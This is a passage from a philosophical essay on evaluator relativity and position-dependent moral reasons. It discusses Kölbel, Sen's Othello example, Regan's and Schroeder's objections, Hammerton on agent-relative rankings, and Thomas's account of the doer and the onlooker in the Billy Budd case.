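Kölbel finds a related mistake in Mark Schroeder's work. The sentence "either Ed didn't steal the money, or he ought to be punished" combines a factual claim with a moral one. Schroeder argues that non-cognitivists can explain such sentences only if all sentences express the same general kind of attitude. Since non-cognitivists deny that moral sentences express beliefs, he thinks they would have to treat every belief, even the belief that grass is green, as a non-cognitive attitude. Kölbel replies that Schroeder has overlooked a third option, which is that beliefs and non-cognitive judgements may be two kinds of one general attitude, judgement.

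These replies remove an argument against non-cognitivism, but they don't show that it is true. They also have a drawback if moral correctness depends on the judge, because the gambling argument is then reliable only when the same person accepts both premises. Suppose "gambling is bad" is correct for Nick but not for Mia, and "getting other people to gamble is bad" is correct for neither. The second premise is then incorrect for Nick. It is correct for Mia, on the usual logical reading, because its "if" part is incorrect for her. If Nick contributes the first premise and Mia the second, they will reach a conclusion that is correct for neither of them. They could not safely combine their moral judgements the way doctors combine test results.

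### Whether morality is like this

Perspectival contents allow a moral judgement to depend on a person in two ways, only one of which is compatible with what Winch and Thomas wanted.

Suppose that Winch would have been correct in Vere's place to think "I ought to refuse", but that Vere would have been incorrect to think it. This works like "I am in danger". Winch's judgement is about Winch, and Vere can express it from his own position by saying "Winch ought to refuse". (Thomas makes this kind of conversion a test for moral judgements.)

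But Lewis's framework of centred worlds can just as easily represent "it was wrong for Vere to condemn Billy" as correct for Winch and incorrect for Vere, as it can with "Apolo is amusing". The two men are judging the same act by the same person, so this is the appraiser relativism that Winch and Thomas both rejected. Someone who wants duties to vary from person to person, without letting the truth about each person's duties vary with the judge, needs an argument for allowing only the first kind of variation, and the framework does not supply one.

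Perspectival contents also don't determine what makes a moral judgement correct. Kölbel suggests, as one possibility among many, that "gambling is bad" is correct for someone if gambling tends to prevent her from achieving her moral goals. Then the captain who spares gentlemen's sons out of respect for birth might be correct to judge that it is bad to hang them. Anyone who thinks he is wrong can require that the goals be defensible, or can say that whether it is bad to hang them has the same correct answer for everyone. Perspectival contents are compatible with both replies, since they include contents that do not vary with the judge.

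Kölbel also suggests, as a starting point, that judgements are beliefs if their contents are correct for everyone or for no one, and non-cognitive if their contents are correct for some people but not others. Taken as a definition, this would make "I am in danger" non-cognitive. But Perry's belief that he is in danger is an ordinary belief about a fact, and if he can see the bear, he knows it is true. A cognitivist such as Thomas can therefore accept that some moral judgements are perspectival and still hold that people can know them to be true. He would have to show separately that any of them are true.

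## Othello and Desdemona: whether an act is worse from the position of the person who did it

Lewis's centred worlds can represent a value that varies from one person to another, but they give us no reason to think that any value does. Sen offered a reason in two papers, *Rights and Agency* (1982) and *Evaluator Relativity and Consequential Evaluation* (1983).

In Shakespeare's play, the general Othello kills his wife Desdemona because his ensign Iago has tricked him into believing she is unfaithful. Sen thinks this state of affairs is worse from Othello's position than from the position of someone who had no part in it. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Sen argues that a person evaluating a state of affairs may be "morally involved" in it, and that their evaluation may have to reflect this. He calls the idea evaluator relativity.

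Sen claims that Othello, judging the murder morally, ought to judge it worse than an onlooker ought to. This is different from claiming that the murder is worse *for* Othello, in the sense of harming him more. Regan illustrates the difference with a story about Jones's hated uncle, who dies just before he would have discovered a cure for Alzheimer's disease and leaves Jones a fortune. The death is good for Jones, but Jones need not think it morally good.

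If Sen is right, the argument that shared values settle the verdict fails at its second step, the premise that two people who face the same situation face the same values. Othello and the onlooker would face the same murder, but its value would differ between their positions. They could still share an evaluative standard if it were a single rule that assigned a ranking of outcomes to every position. (Thomas thinks that Sen runs two different ideas together, and that the dependence on position belongs in the theory of practical reasoning, not the theory of value. He keeps the values the same for everyone and looks for the difference in people's reasons.)

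Othello cannot make the murder less bad by choosing to view it as an onlooker would, because his position is not up to him. Sen later combined position relativity with what he called authorship invariance, the requirement that the value seen from a given position not depend on who occupies it. Anyone else who had done what Othello did would have to judge it the same way he should. For Sen, this is why values that depend on position can still be objective.

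### Who acts and who judges

Sen distinguished three kinds of relativity by asking what a person may do and what he may permit someone else to do. In each case we have to describe the act without mentioning anyone's relationships, so we can describe it as "help Tommy" but not as "help your own son."

- **Doer relativity:** one person's verdict on an act depends on who does it. A pacifist may think that he must not fight, but that he may let his neighbour fight.
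- **Viewer relativity:** the verdict on one person's act depends on who is judging it. Jones may help Tommy instead of John, but John's father may not stand by and let him.
- **Self-evaluation relativity:** two people reach different verdicts when each judges his own doing of the act. Jones may help Tommy instead of John, but Smith may not.

Evaluator relativity is the counterpart of viewer relativity for the value of outcomes. Regan credits Sen with showing that viewer relativity never occurs without either doer relativity or self-evaluation relativity. Suppose Smith and Jones reach different verdicts on Jones's doing an act. If Smith would judge his own doing of the same act differently from Jones's, that is doer relativity. If he would judge the two alike, then his verdict on his own act differs from Jones's verdict on Jones's own act, which is self-evaluation relativity.

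The table gives an example of each pair of kinds occurring without the third. In the first two rows, the act is helping Tommy instead of John.

| Shared view | Jones on Jones | Jones on Smith | Smith on Jones | Smith on Smith | Kinds of relativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each father should help his own son | Yes | No | Yes | No | Doer, self-evaluation |
| Each father should see that his own son gets help, whoever gives it | Yes | Yes | No | No | Viewer, self-evaluation |
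| Each man must not fight but may let the other fight | No | Yes | Yes | No | Doer, viewer |

According to Regan, the view in the first row would not capture how parents usually feel. A father who held only that view would not mind whether he helped his own son or got a neighbour to help the neighbour's son, since either way a father would be helping his own child.

### Making room for constraints

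Consequentialists hold that people ought to bring about the best outcome they can. Critics usually object that this leaves no room for deontic constraints, such as a rule against killing one person even to prevent two other killings. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, explains how evaluator relativity could make room for such constraints, though he opposes the view.

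Suppose Hans and Jens are each about to commit a murder, and Franz can stop them only by committing one himself. Many people think he must not do so. A consequentialist cannot explain this by saying that murders are worse than other deaths, because there is murder whatever Franz does. Nor can she say that Franz's murders are worse than anyone else's. Nothing about Franz makes them special, and if they were worse, Hans ought to commit a murder whenever that would prevent one by Franz. She needs Franz's murder to be worse than the other two together. But the same prohibition would apply to Hans or Jens in his place, so she also needs each of their murders to be worse than the other two together, and no single ranking can meet all three requirements.

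The solution is to give each man his own ranking. Suppose a murder has a value of −10 relative to the man who commits it and −1 relative to every other man.

| Outcome | Relative to Franz | Relative to Hans | Relative to Jens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franz commits one murder | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| Hans and Jens commit one each | −2 | −11 | −11 |

If each man ought to bring about the outcome that is best relative to him, Franz ought to refrain, and so ought Hans if he is ever in Franz's place. But with these numbers, a man ought to commit a murder if it would prevent eleven others. Hammerton (2020) points out in *Relativized Rankings* that someone who wants an absolute constraint can rank a killing that a person commits as worse, relative to her, than any number of killings by other people.

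This solution requires an outcome to include who did what as well as who died. It also allows Hans to agree that Franz ought to refrain, even though that outcome is worse relative to Hans. Hammerton stresses that only the value of outcomes varies with the evaluator. Whether Franz acted rightly has one answer, which depends on the ranking relative to Franz. So evaluator relativity does not commit Sen to the appraiser relativism that Winch rejected.

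Some philosophers, including Tom Dougherty, have tried to explain constraints with a single ranking, on which killing someone to prevent other killings is an especially bad kind of killing. Hammerton replies with a case in which nobody kills for that reason. Suppose I can make sure either that I don't kill someone in revenge or that you don't. The constraint requires me to give priority to making sure that I don't, and a shared aim of avoiding killings meant to prevent other killings cannot explain why.

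Even a separate ranking for each person may not be enough to account for the constraint. Hammerton imagines a Raskolnikov who knows that he will soon give in to homicidal urges and kill several people, and that he can prevent this only by killing one person now. On the numbers above, one killing would have a value of -10 relative to him and three would have a value of -30, so he ought to kill now. Many people who accept the constraint think he still must not kill. To agree with them, a consequentialist has to let the ranking vary with time as well, so that a killing Raskolnikov commits now is worse, relative to him now, than several he will commit later.

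That change creates a difficulty for Sen's example. If a killing is especially bad relative to the killer because he is doing it now, it does not follow that Desdemona's murder is still worse from Othello's position the next morning. Someone who holds both claims has to argue for the second separately.

### Mount Everest and a broken leg

Sen supported his view with an analogy. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both claims can be objectively true. Perhaps the value of a murder similarly depends on the evaluator's position.

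Everest's beauty suits Sen's purpose better than the moon's apparent size would. The moon has an actual size, which explains how large it looks from each place and lets us correct mistakes about its size. There may be no such fact about how beautiful Everest is apart from how it looks from different places. Sen allows that something could be good from every position, but he thinks its goodness would still be positional.

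Regan agrees with Sen about Everest but thinks the analogy fails for moral value. He imagines that Tommy has broken his leg. Jones calls this terrible, while Smith calls it a shame but not as bad as Jones makes out. Regan asks how both could be right. When two people look at Everest from different sides, different patterns of light reach their eyes, which fully explains why the mountain looks different to them. We can also distinguish between how the mountain looks from a given place and someone's judgement that this look is beautiful. But Jones and Smith don't receive different patterns of "moral light", and the way the broken leg looks morally to Jones just is his judgement that it is terrible.

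Sen might answer that Jones sees his own son's broken leg, while Smith sees the broken leg of someone else's son. But these are two descriptions of the same leg, whereas Everest's southern and eastern appearances are different things. Regan also considers having Jones evaluate how the accident affects Jones's relationships, and Smith evaluate how it affects Smith's. They would then be evaluating different things, but Jones would have to care about the boy essentially as "my son" and not as Tommy. Regan finds this unacceptable and expects Sen would too.

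The objection shows that the analogy does not explain how both fathers could be right, but it does not show that they cannot be. How a person ought to respond can depend on their position even when everyone perceives the same things. Othello ought to feel guilty about Desdemona's death and an onlooker ought not to, even if they know exactly the same things about it. Guilt is not a judgement about how bad an outcome is, so the example does not establish what Sen needs, but it suggests that he could look for the effect of position in how people ought to respond to an event.

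### What "good from Jones's point of view" could mean

Regan's main objection would apply even if goodness did vary with the point of view. Traditional consequentialists want to explain why an act is right by how good its consequences are. Regan considers three things Sen could mean by calling an outcome good from Jones's point of view and argues that none allows this explanation.

Jones may call the outcome good without referring to his own point of view. Suppose Smith helps John instead of Tommy. Jones then has to say that Smith acted rightly but produced the worse outcome. If asked why the act was right, he can say that its outcome was best from Smith's point of view. But Jones thinks Smith's ranking of the outcomes is mistaken. That mistake might explain why Smith thought he was acting rightly, or excuse him, but it cannot be what made the act right.

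If Jones instead used Smith's ranking to evaluate the consequences of Smith's acts, he would sometimes have to give the same outcome two incompatible values. This would happen when an outcome results from what both men do, for example when Jones influences Smith.

**Jones's ranking covers outcomes only as results of his own acts.** This removes the contradiction, because we use Jones's ranking when we ask what Jones should do and Smith's when we ask what Smith should do, even if the outcome is the same. But "good from Jones's point of view" now means only "what Jones is required to bring about", so it cannot explain why he is required to help Tommy. Regan adds that such a ranking gives no reason why anyone should have the aim.

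**The outcome is good relative to Jones.** On this reading, Jones's claim includes the point of view, as when someone calls Everest beautiful from the south. Smith can agree that Tommy's broken leg is worse relative to Jones, and Jones can agree that it is less bad relative to Smith. They can also rank outcomes that neither of them could affect. Regan is confident that this is what Sen means.

Regan then asks why Jones should act on the ranking relative to Jones instead of the one relative to Smith. Jones will naturally say "because it's mine", but this doesn't satisfy Regan, because Jones accepts that both rankings are correct. Jones occupies his position "empirically", as Tommy's father, but nothing in his evaluations makes that position more important than Smith's. If Jones says that everyone ought to act on the ranking relative to their own position, he is adding a rule about action,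 and the goodness of outcomes no longer explains by itself why his act is right.

Regan sees a further difference from the Everest example. Someone standing south of Everest need not think it better for the mountain to be beautiful from there than from the east. But when Jones acts, he has to favour one point of view over the other.

Regan admits that this argument is weaker than the other two, and that he may seem to demand too much of an explanation. He replies that an agent-neutral theory has only one ranking, so nobody has to ask which one to act on. This is a real difference, but a consequentialist with a single ranking must still explain why someone who agrees that an outcome would be best ought to bring it about. If the explanation is that good things are by nature things people have reason to bring about, Sen might similarly say that things good relative to Jones are by nature things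 Jones has reason to bring about.

### Sen's answer

Sen replied in 1983 that a ranking can depend on a position without every position being equally relevant to the person who has to act. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Sen says that a ranking might be relative to various roles, but for the person acting "one of these roles is his own", and this "closes" the system and determines the solution.

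Sen is right that evaluator relativity can give Jones definite guidance. A notice in a theatre might tell people to leave by the nearest exit. Which exit is nearest depends on where someone is sitting, but nobody in the back row wonders whether to use the exit nearest the front row. But Regan wanted to know why Jones ought to follow the guidance, and never denied that Jones could work out what it was. The reason for the theatre rule is obvious, since people get out fastest if each of them uses the nearest exit. Sen's reply does not similarly explain why people should act on their own rankings.

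It also works only if the person has a position before he acts. Jones has one, because he is Tommy's father whatever he decides. Hammerton describes a case from James Dreier's 2018 work in which we have no such position. Suppose we can bring many more people into existence, all with very good lives, at a small loss to ourselves. If we do, we can say that the good lives outweigh our loss. If we don't, we can say that we avoided a loss and that there is nobody whose good life we failed to count. Dreier suggests that each possible world may be better relative to those who live in it. But we cannot use the ranking for our own world to choose, because our choice decides which world that is.

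In 1983, Regan came close to the explanation that later philosophers gave. He wrote that the nearest he could get to understanding Sen was the thought that Jones ought to care more about Tommy's broken leg than Smith does. But he thought this was a rather different idea and did not pursue it.

### Electrons and oranges

Schroeder asks the more basic question of what being good relative to someone has to do with being good. He hyphenates "good-relative-to" to show that it is a technical term. A philosopher can give each person a separate ranking, as in the case of Franz, Hans and Jens, without explaining what it means for one outcome to rank above another.

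"Good-relative-to" may name something we understand only through the theory, as "electron" does. People had no ordinary idea of an electron before physicists introduced the term, and we believe in electrons because they help to explain what we observe. In that case, Schroeder says, the name should not matter. He imagines "Agent-Relative Orangeology", the theory that each person ought to bring about the most of what is orange-relative-to her. If both terms merely stand for whatever would make the theory work, this is Sen's kind of theory under another name, yet nobody would find it attractive. Schroeder concludes that evaluator relativity seems appealing only because the word "good" makes us think of something we already understand.

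The familiar idea of something being good *for* a person is the wrong one here. Tax policies can be good for a politician's friends, and rain can be good for trees. But duties to family and friends sometimes require sacrifices, so what Jones ought to bring about may be worse for Jones.

The same problem affects the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best available outcome, which draws many people to consequentialism. Douglas Portmore claimed that evaluator relativity could preserve this idea while allowing for constraints. Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, replied that it cannot, because of how indexicals work. If "best" refers to the speaker's position, as "here" refers to the speaker's location, then when Jones says "anyone may bring about the best outcome", he implies that Smith may help Tommy instead of John, which the parental rule forbids. Jones could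 say instead that each person may bring about what is best relative to that person, but Schroeder thinks the original idea appealed to us because we understood "best" in the ordinary, agent-neutral sense.

Hammerton describes two kinds of answer. The first, from Dreier and others, looks for relative value in ordinary moral talk. Suppose a mother rescues two strangers from a flood and leaves her own child to drown. A critic might say that, from her position as a parent, her child's drowning was worse than the strangers' drowning would have been. Here "worse" is a moral word, and it depends on her position. But the critic could instead say that she should have put her own child first, which does not mention the value of outcomes. People sometimes call an outcome worse from someone's position, but this is only weak evidence that they believe in relative value.

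### What a person ought to prefer

The other answer, which Portmore and Michael Smith have defended, uses a "fitting attitude" account of value, on which a state of affairs is good if it is fitting to desire that it come about. What it is fitting to desire may depend on who desires it. If two children could enjoy the same treat, it may be fitting for a parent to prefer that her own child get it and for a bystander not to mind which child does. "Better relative to Jones" then means roughly "what it is fitting for Jones to prefer", which people understood before they had heard of evaluator relativity.

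This also partly answers Regan. If Jones asks why he should act on the ranking relative to himself, we can reply that it consists of the preferences he ought to have. It would be odd for him to ask why he should not act on the preferences Smith ought to have.

Not everyone will accept the account. Moore thought that goodness could not be explained in other terms, and if he was right, it is hard to see why goodness should vary from person to person. The account also doesn't show by itself that goodness varies. On one version that Hammerton discusses, a person who calls one outcome better is judging that she would prefer it if her preferences were fully informed, coherent and unified. If everyone's preferences would agree under those conditions, there would be one correct ranking. Someone who uses this version to defend the parental rule therefore has to show that Jones and Smith would still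 prefer different things.

Schroeder objected that the account cannot explain why constraints seem paradoxical. It would be better, in the ordinary sense, if Franz committed one murder than if Hans and Jens committed two, but Franz still must not do it. On a fitting attitude account, every value is relative to somebody, so presumably one outcome is better in the ordinary sense when it is better relative to everyone. Since that includes Franz, his committing the murder would have to be both better and worse relative to him, which is a contradiction.

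Jussi Suikkanen answers that "better" in its ordinary sense might mean better relative to an impartial spectator. The contradiction then disappears, since Franz is not that spectator. Smith instead distinguishes features of an outcome that count for everyone from features that count only for some people. If a child narrowly escapes a falling tree, everyone can be glad that a child is safe, but only the child's parents can be glad because it is *their* child. We can similarly split the −10 for Franz's murder in the earlier table into −1 because someone commits a murder, which counts for everyone, and −9 because *he* commits it, which counts only for him. The features that count for everyone favour one murder over two, by −1 to −2, but for Franz the further −9 outweighs that difference. Smith's answer seems better to me, because Franz might ask why he should care what a spectator prefers.

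### Whether the ranking explains the verdict

Even if we understand relative value, it may not explain anything. Suppose an examiner's daughter is competing for a prize. It may be fitting for the examiner to hope her daughter wins, but she must not give her the prize unless her daughter deserves it. A defender of relative value can say that an outcome in which the examiner cheats is worse relative to her than one in which her daughter loses. That gives the right verdict, but the obvious reason to rank the outcomes this way is that we already think cheating is wrong.

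Philosophers call this procedure "consequentializing". They start with a verdict from another moral theory and choose a ranking of outcomes that produces it. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* traces the suspicion that such moves are gimmicks to Robert Nozick in 1974. It also quotes Paul Hurley's complaint that the ranking may be "an explanatory fifth wheel", and reports that Parfit, in 2017, shared Schroeder's doubts about whether the ranking is of goodness in any familiar sense. The chapter is nevertheless sympathetic to the procedure. It notes that Portmore, rather than simply copying verdicts, would have us revise our judgements about which acts are right and which outcomes are better in the light of each other, until they fit together. Two theories could then agree about every act and still give different explanations of why the acts are right. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative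 Value* is less sympathetic. It argues that agent-relative restrictions are incompatible with the claim that all reasons for action come from value.

Portmore's method requires some judgements about outcomes that do not depend on what anyone ought to do, and we can look for them in cases where nobody has a choice. Suppose a woman hears that one of two passengers on a boat has drowned, and that one of the two was her mother. She ought to hope that her mother survived, while someone who knew neither passenger need not hope for either. She has nothing to decide, so we are not inferring her preference from a duty to act. Hammerton uses a similar example and concludes that the mother's drowning is worse relative to her child.

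The woman could instead say that the stranger's death would be just as bad as her mother's but that she is bound to mind it less, as Regan's parents admit that a benefit to a neighbour's child is just as good as the same benefit to their own. The difference may be partly verbal. If "worse relative to her" only means that she ought to prefer that it not happen, she can accept Hammerton's conclusion and still think both deaths are equally bad. But the choice of words affects what we mean by sharing values. People who agree that both deaths are equally bad may still have reason to hope for different things, and so have different reasons to act when one of them can save only one passenger.

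We can test Sen's own example in the same way. Suppose Othello wakes with no memory of the night and learns that either he or Iago killed Desdemona. Should he hope that it was Iago? An onlooker might hope so too, since it may be worse to die at the hands of one's own husband. But Sen needs Othello to have a further moral reason that the onlooker lacks. Othello would understandably hope that he was not the murderer, but he might hope so for his own sake, because he could not bear to have done it. That would make Iago's guilt better *for* him without making it morally better relative to him. Unlike the woman's hope, which is for her mother, Othello's extra hope does nothing for Desdemona, who is dead either way.

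## The doer and the onlooker: Thomas's answer to the Vere case

Sen and Thomas agree that Othello stands in a special moral relation to Desdemona's murder. Sen thinks this makes the murder worse from Othello's position. Thomas thinks the murder is equally bad whoever judges it, but that a person's reasons for acting vary with his position. He hoped this would explain how Winch and Vere could agree about the values in Billy's case, reach different verdicts, and both be right.

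Thomas wants to avoid two simpler explanations. One is non-cognitivism. The other, which he associates with Raimond Gaita, is that Winch and Vere both saw the values correctly but differed in character, and that ethics is too personal to allow impartial reasons. Thomas also changes the example, because Winch left it unclear whether he and Vere were judging by the same values. Thomas considers only cases where two people broadly agree on what matters, and he prefers real cases to fictional ones. The article was his first in philosophy. In *Alan Thomas, Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Thomas (2026) describes its topic as the ethical relevance of the first person, which is also the topic of his most recent book.

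### One judgement with two aspects

Thomas starts from Wiggins's distinction between specific evaluations and practical attitudes. A specific evaluation, such as "That was cruel", is a judgement that something has a certain value, and it is true or false. Someone who takes up a practical attitude is disposed to act, and Wiggins did not think this was a matter of knowing anything. He compared practical reasoning to mathematics as constructivists understand it, in which people partly discover and partly invent the results. Wiggins soon changed his mind about this. Thomas keeps the distinction but drops Wiggins's use of plural values to explain the different verdicts, because Guttenplan had persuaded him that plural values might still leave a single best verdict.

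Thomas applies the distinction to two aspects of the same judgement. As a belief, the thought that condemning Billy would put an innocent man to death is true or false, and someone can know that it is true. A captain can also act on it by refusing, for that reason, to condemn Billy. It is then part of what Thomas, following Kant, calls a maxim, which is a proposed act described as the person sees it when he decides. A belief ought to be true, while a maxim ought to be one that others could accept from an impartial standpoint. Thomas does not think that moral reasons come from two sources, values and a separate list of prohibitions.

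Thomas also wants to keep the claim that reasons cannot change unless the weighted values do. To allow for the Vere case, he has to read this claim in the looser way, applying it to each position separately, so that the doer and the onlooker may have different reasons. He can then also accept Guttenplan's point, since there could be a single best verdict for each position.

### Points of view

Thomas draws on the philosopher Adrian Moore's 1987 article "Points of View" to explain why reasons vary with position and values do not. Moore distinguishes absolute from perspectival representations, where a representation is a judgement, a thought, an assertion or something similar. A perspectival representation is from a point of view, and an absolute one is not.

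Moore's later essay *The Metaphysics of Perspective* illustrates this with the weather. Suppose I truly say "It is humid" on 25 June and "It is snowing" on 25 December. I cannot report both facts by saying "It is humid and it is snowing", because the truth of each sentence depends on when I say it. Moore thinks colour works similarly. We say truly that lemons are yellow, and a creature whose senses were incompatible with ours might say something else true about them, but we could not convey both truths by joining the statements with "and".

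We can often remove the perspective from a judgement. For example, we can replace "it is humid today" with a statement about 25 June, which anyone can use on any day. Thomas, following Moore, calls this version an "external counterpart". If a judgement has one, its point of view is part of how we express it, not of what we express. Moore thinks even the dated statement is not completely absolute, because nobody can refer to a particular thing from no point of view.

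Thomas does not count every kind of dependence on an observer as perspectival. In relativity theory, measurements depend on the observer's frame of reference but not on what sort of creature the observer is. The apparent size of the moon is similar, since a camera on a spacecraft would record what an astronaut there saw. Our colour concepts, however, depend on the kind of eyes we have.

### The transformation test

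Some perspectival judgements seem objective and others do not. Thomas tells them apart by asking whether we can systematically transform a judgement made from one point of view into judgements made from others. He thinks that if we can, perspective affects only our access to the facts, and that otherwise the judgement is perspectival "through and through".

We have to apply the test to a group of people who can make the same kind of judgement. When one person calls a lemon yellow, others with normal sight agree. Creatures with different senses might not have our concept of yellow, but our judgements are stable among us, so we are content to say that lemons really are yellow. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to taste a lemon, "qualia", and some doubt that they exist. If they do, each person knows her own by having them, and we cannot convert her knowledge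 of how a lemon tastes to her into someone else's. Thomas thinks this is why we hesitate to call judgements about qualia objective.

Thomas calls judgements that pass the test "perspectivally invariant" and those that fail it "perspective dependent". Judgements of value pass because a person can judge that an act was cruel whether he did it, suffered it or only heard about it, and he will be right or wrong for the same reasons as anyone else. Maxims fail because a person's reasons for acting depend on whether he is the one who would do the act. Thomas describes the space of reasons as curved, unlike the space of values.

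But "transform" could mean two things. It might mean that the same judgement remains correct whoever makes it. "That was cruel" then passes the test and "I ought to refuse" fails, but "I am in danger" also fails, even though it can be a plain statement of fact. Or it might mean that we have a rule for converting a judgement made from one position into the corresponding judgement made from another. "I am in danger" then passes, because if Perry thinks it, Betty can think "Perry is in danger". But "I ought to refuse" also passes, because if Vere thinks it, Winch can think "Vere ought to refuse". The test gives "I ought to refuse" and "I am in danger" the same result on either reading, so it doesn't group maxims with the taste of a lemon and the belief that one is in danger with the colour of a lemon.

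Thomas himself gives reason to think that maxims pass under the second reading. He says that Vere's and Winch's judgements contain hidden indexicals. If so, they should have external counterparts, as "it is humid today" does. He also says that people can give true moral advice of the form "if I were you". An onlooker can do this only if she can work out what the doer has reason to do.

As Perry's examples showed, something is lost when "I ought to refuse" is converted to "Vere ought to refuse", because the second will not lead Vere to refuse unless he realises that he is Vere. Thomas may mean this when he says that perspective exhausts this aspect of a maxim's content. But the same thing is lost in converting the conclusions of two captains who both correctly think "I ought to refuse", so the loss does not explain how two captains could correctly reach different verdicts.

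Jerry Fodor made a related objection to Moore's 1997 book, which has the same title as Moore's article, in "Cat's Whiskers" in the *London Review of Books*. "It's raining" can be true in one place and false in another, but it isn't subjective. "Red is warmer than green" is different, because it might be true for me and false for you, or there might be no fact of the matter. Fodor thinks indexicals affect what a sentence says, whereas objectivity has to do with whether what it says is true.

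This makes the comparison between maxims and qualia look misleading, but it helps Thomas overall. If "I ought to refuse" is like "it's raining", a person can be right or wrong about his reasons even if they depend on his position. Thomas similarly describes reasons in a footnote as indexed to a location but not constituted by it. He would still need to argue that "I ought to refuse" is like "it's raining" rather than "red is warmer than green", since Kölbel's perspectival contents can represent both kinds of claim.

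### The place and the person in it

Thomas uses "location" to mean only whether a person is the doer or the onlooker. It does not include fatherhood or Vere's character.

Thomas denies that imagining being in Vere's position gives an onlooker Vere's reason for acting. He follows Bernard Williams, who thought that sympathising with people was different from becoming them. Williams was criticising R. M. Hare's suggestion that we should decide moral questions as if a single "World Agent" had everyone's desires, and he remarked that anyone with such conflicting projects would be "in bad shape". However well Winch imagines the cabin, he is not the one who will condemn Billy or refuse to. But Vere's reason does not depend on his being Vere, since anyone else in command would have it too.

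For Thomas, moral reasons remain impartial because Vere can accept that any other doer would have the same reason, and other people can accept that Vere has it. Thomas agrees with Winch that we cannot derive a substantive requirement of impartiality from the meaning of "ought". He treats impartiality as a norm within moral practice that we use to check the reasons we already have, not to generate new ones.

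Thomas keeps cognitivism because the doer and the onlooker can know the same values. Those values depend on human concepts, and perhaps on the concepts of a particular culture, but he does not think this prevents us from knowing them, any more than the nature of our eyes prevents us from knowing that lemons are yellow.

Because Thomas leaves out character, he does not have to excuse the captain who cannot bring himself to hang a gentleman's son. He agrees with Winch that people can learn about themselves by making a moral decision, and that we can understand Vere's decision only by imagining how he reached it. But Thomas distinguishes how Vere reached his conclusion from whether it was correct. Even if Vere were psychologically incapable of recognising a reason to refuse, he would still have that reason. Craig Taylor thinks that what a person ought to do may depend on what is morally possible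 for him, and anyone who agrees will say that Thomas leaves out what was most interesting in Winch's example.

### Whether Sen counts the murder twice

Thomas objects that Sen counts the same evil twice. If Desdemona's murder has a value of −10 from an onlooker's position and −15 from Othello's, Thomas would ask what the extra −5 is for, since the −10 already covers the only murder. He compares Sen to philosophers who believe in special perspectival facts as well as ordinary ones. Moore, by contrast, does not think that "it is humid today" reports a fact that people can convey only today. Thomas similarly thinks that Othello has a special perspective on an ordinary fact.

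Sen could reply that the −10 is for the murder and the −5 is for Othello's having committed it. Stealing from a friend can likewise be bad both as a theft and as a betrayal, and objecting to both is not double counting. Thomas could answer that an onlooker also knows that Othello did it, so if this makes the outcome worse, it should do so in the onlooker's ranking too. That is a reasonable doubt about Sen's view, but it assumes that anything bad about an outcome is equally bad from every position, which Sen denies. The complaint about double counting therefore adds little to that doubt.

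Thomas has a better argument. Many of us think that Othello has a special relation to the murder, and also that the murder is no more evil from his point of view than from anyone else's. Thomas can accept both thoughts because he explains the special relation by Othello's reasons rather than by the value of the outcome. Sen seems forced to reject the second thought. A defender of relative value might try to keep it by saying that "evil" ordinarily means bad relative to an impartial spectator, but Thomas's account is simpler because it needs only one scale of value.

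However, Thomas's answer does not fit Othello very well. The special reason it describes belongs to someone who might do an act. Before the murder, Othello hardly needs that reason, since Desdemona's death would be reason enough not to kill her. After the murder, he can no longer act on it. The next morning, he differs from an onlooker because he ought to feel guilty, and a reason against killing her does not by itself explain why.

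The doer's special reason can change what he ought to do only if the other reasons do not already rule out the act. They might not rule it out if the evil will occur whatever he does, or if something worse will happen if he refuses.

### "Only not through me"

Thomas finds the doer's special reason in *Nobel Lecture* (1972), where the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn argued that violence always depends on lies. He thought a violent regime usually just requires people to go along with its lies, rather than attacking them directly. An ordinary brave person can refuse. That person's rule is to let the lie come into the world, and "let it even reign supreme—only not through me." Solzhenitsyn asked more of writers and artists, who he thought could defeat the lie.

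The philosopher Jonathan Glover had discussed this as a general principle in a 1975 paper that later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He considers a scientist who could take a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but he knows that someone else will do it if he refuses. He has a large family to support, has little chance of finding another job, and is too obscure for his refusal to influence anyone. If only the consequences matter, he should probably take the job, but if he follows Solzhenitsyn's principle, he should turn it down. Consequences still matter under that principle, since he objects to the work because its results are bad, but it also matters to him whether he is the one who brings them about.

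Glover rejects Solzhenitsyn's principle because he thinks someone who follows it may avoid doing harm himself while other people suffer as a result. He takes an example from Williams, in which soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to release nineteen if a foreign visitor shoots the other one. If the visitor refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty, including the man he would have shot. The principle implies that it would be worse for the visitor to shoot that man than to refuse, knowing that a soldier will shoot him. Glover doubts that doing harm is worse than deliberately allowing the same harm.

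He also suspects that people accept the principle because they confuse judging acts with judging those who do them. We admire Solzhenitsyn's courage, but it does not follow that we should always act as he would. If the visitor said "I just can't do it", we could admire his horror of killing and still think it had led him to the wrong decision. Glover would be less forgiving if the visitor said that he had to preserve his integrity even if nineteen people died as a result. He compares this attitude to a story in *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel starts to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. Other sinners grab hold of her, and she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. The onion breaks, and she falls back.

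Thomas addresses the charge of self-indulgence. When someone says "I just cannot do it" because of Solzhenitsyn's principle, his reason is that he would be the one doing it, not that he is the particular person he is. His remark is partly about himself, but he is not asking for an exemption he would refuse to others.

This answers the charge that the visitor thinks he is special. It does not answer Glover's complaint that he gives too much weight to keeping his hands clean, because a rule can treat all doers alike and still have terrible consequences for other people. If the old woman had said that everyone may keep their own onion, she would have been impartial, but the others would still have been left in the lake. To defend the visitor, Thomas would have to show that nobody could reasonably reject the visitor's rule, not even the nineteen captives who will die because of it. He says he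 cannot fully specify the test of impartial acceptability in his article, so he leaves open whether the visitor's refusal would pass.

### Back to the captain's cabin

Even if doers have a special reason, it is hard to see how that reason explains the disagreement between Winch and Vere. Winch imagined himself as the captain who had to decide. Both men would then be doers facing the same values, so on Thomas's account they should have the same reasons. If instead Winch is only watching, we have to ask what he is judging.

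| Winch's question | Winch's position | Vere's position | Can both be right if they give different answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If I were captain, ought I to condemn Billy? | Imagined doer | Doer | No, because their positions and values are the same |
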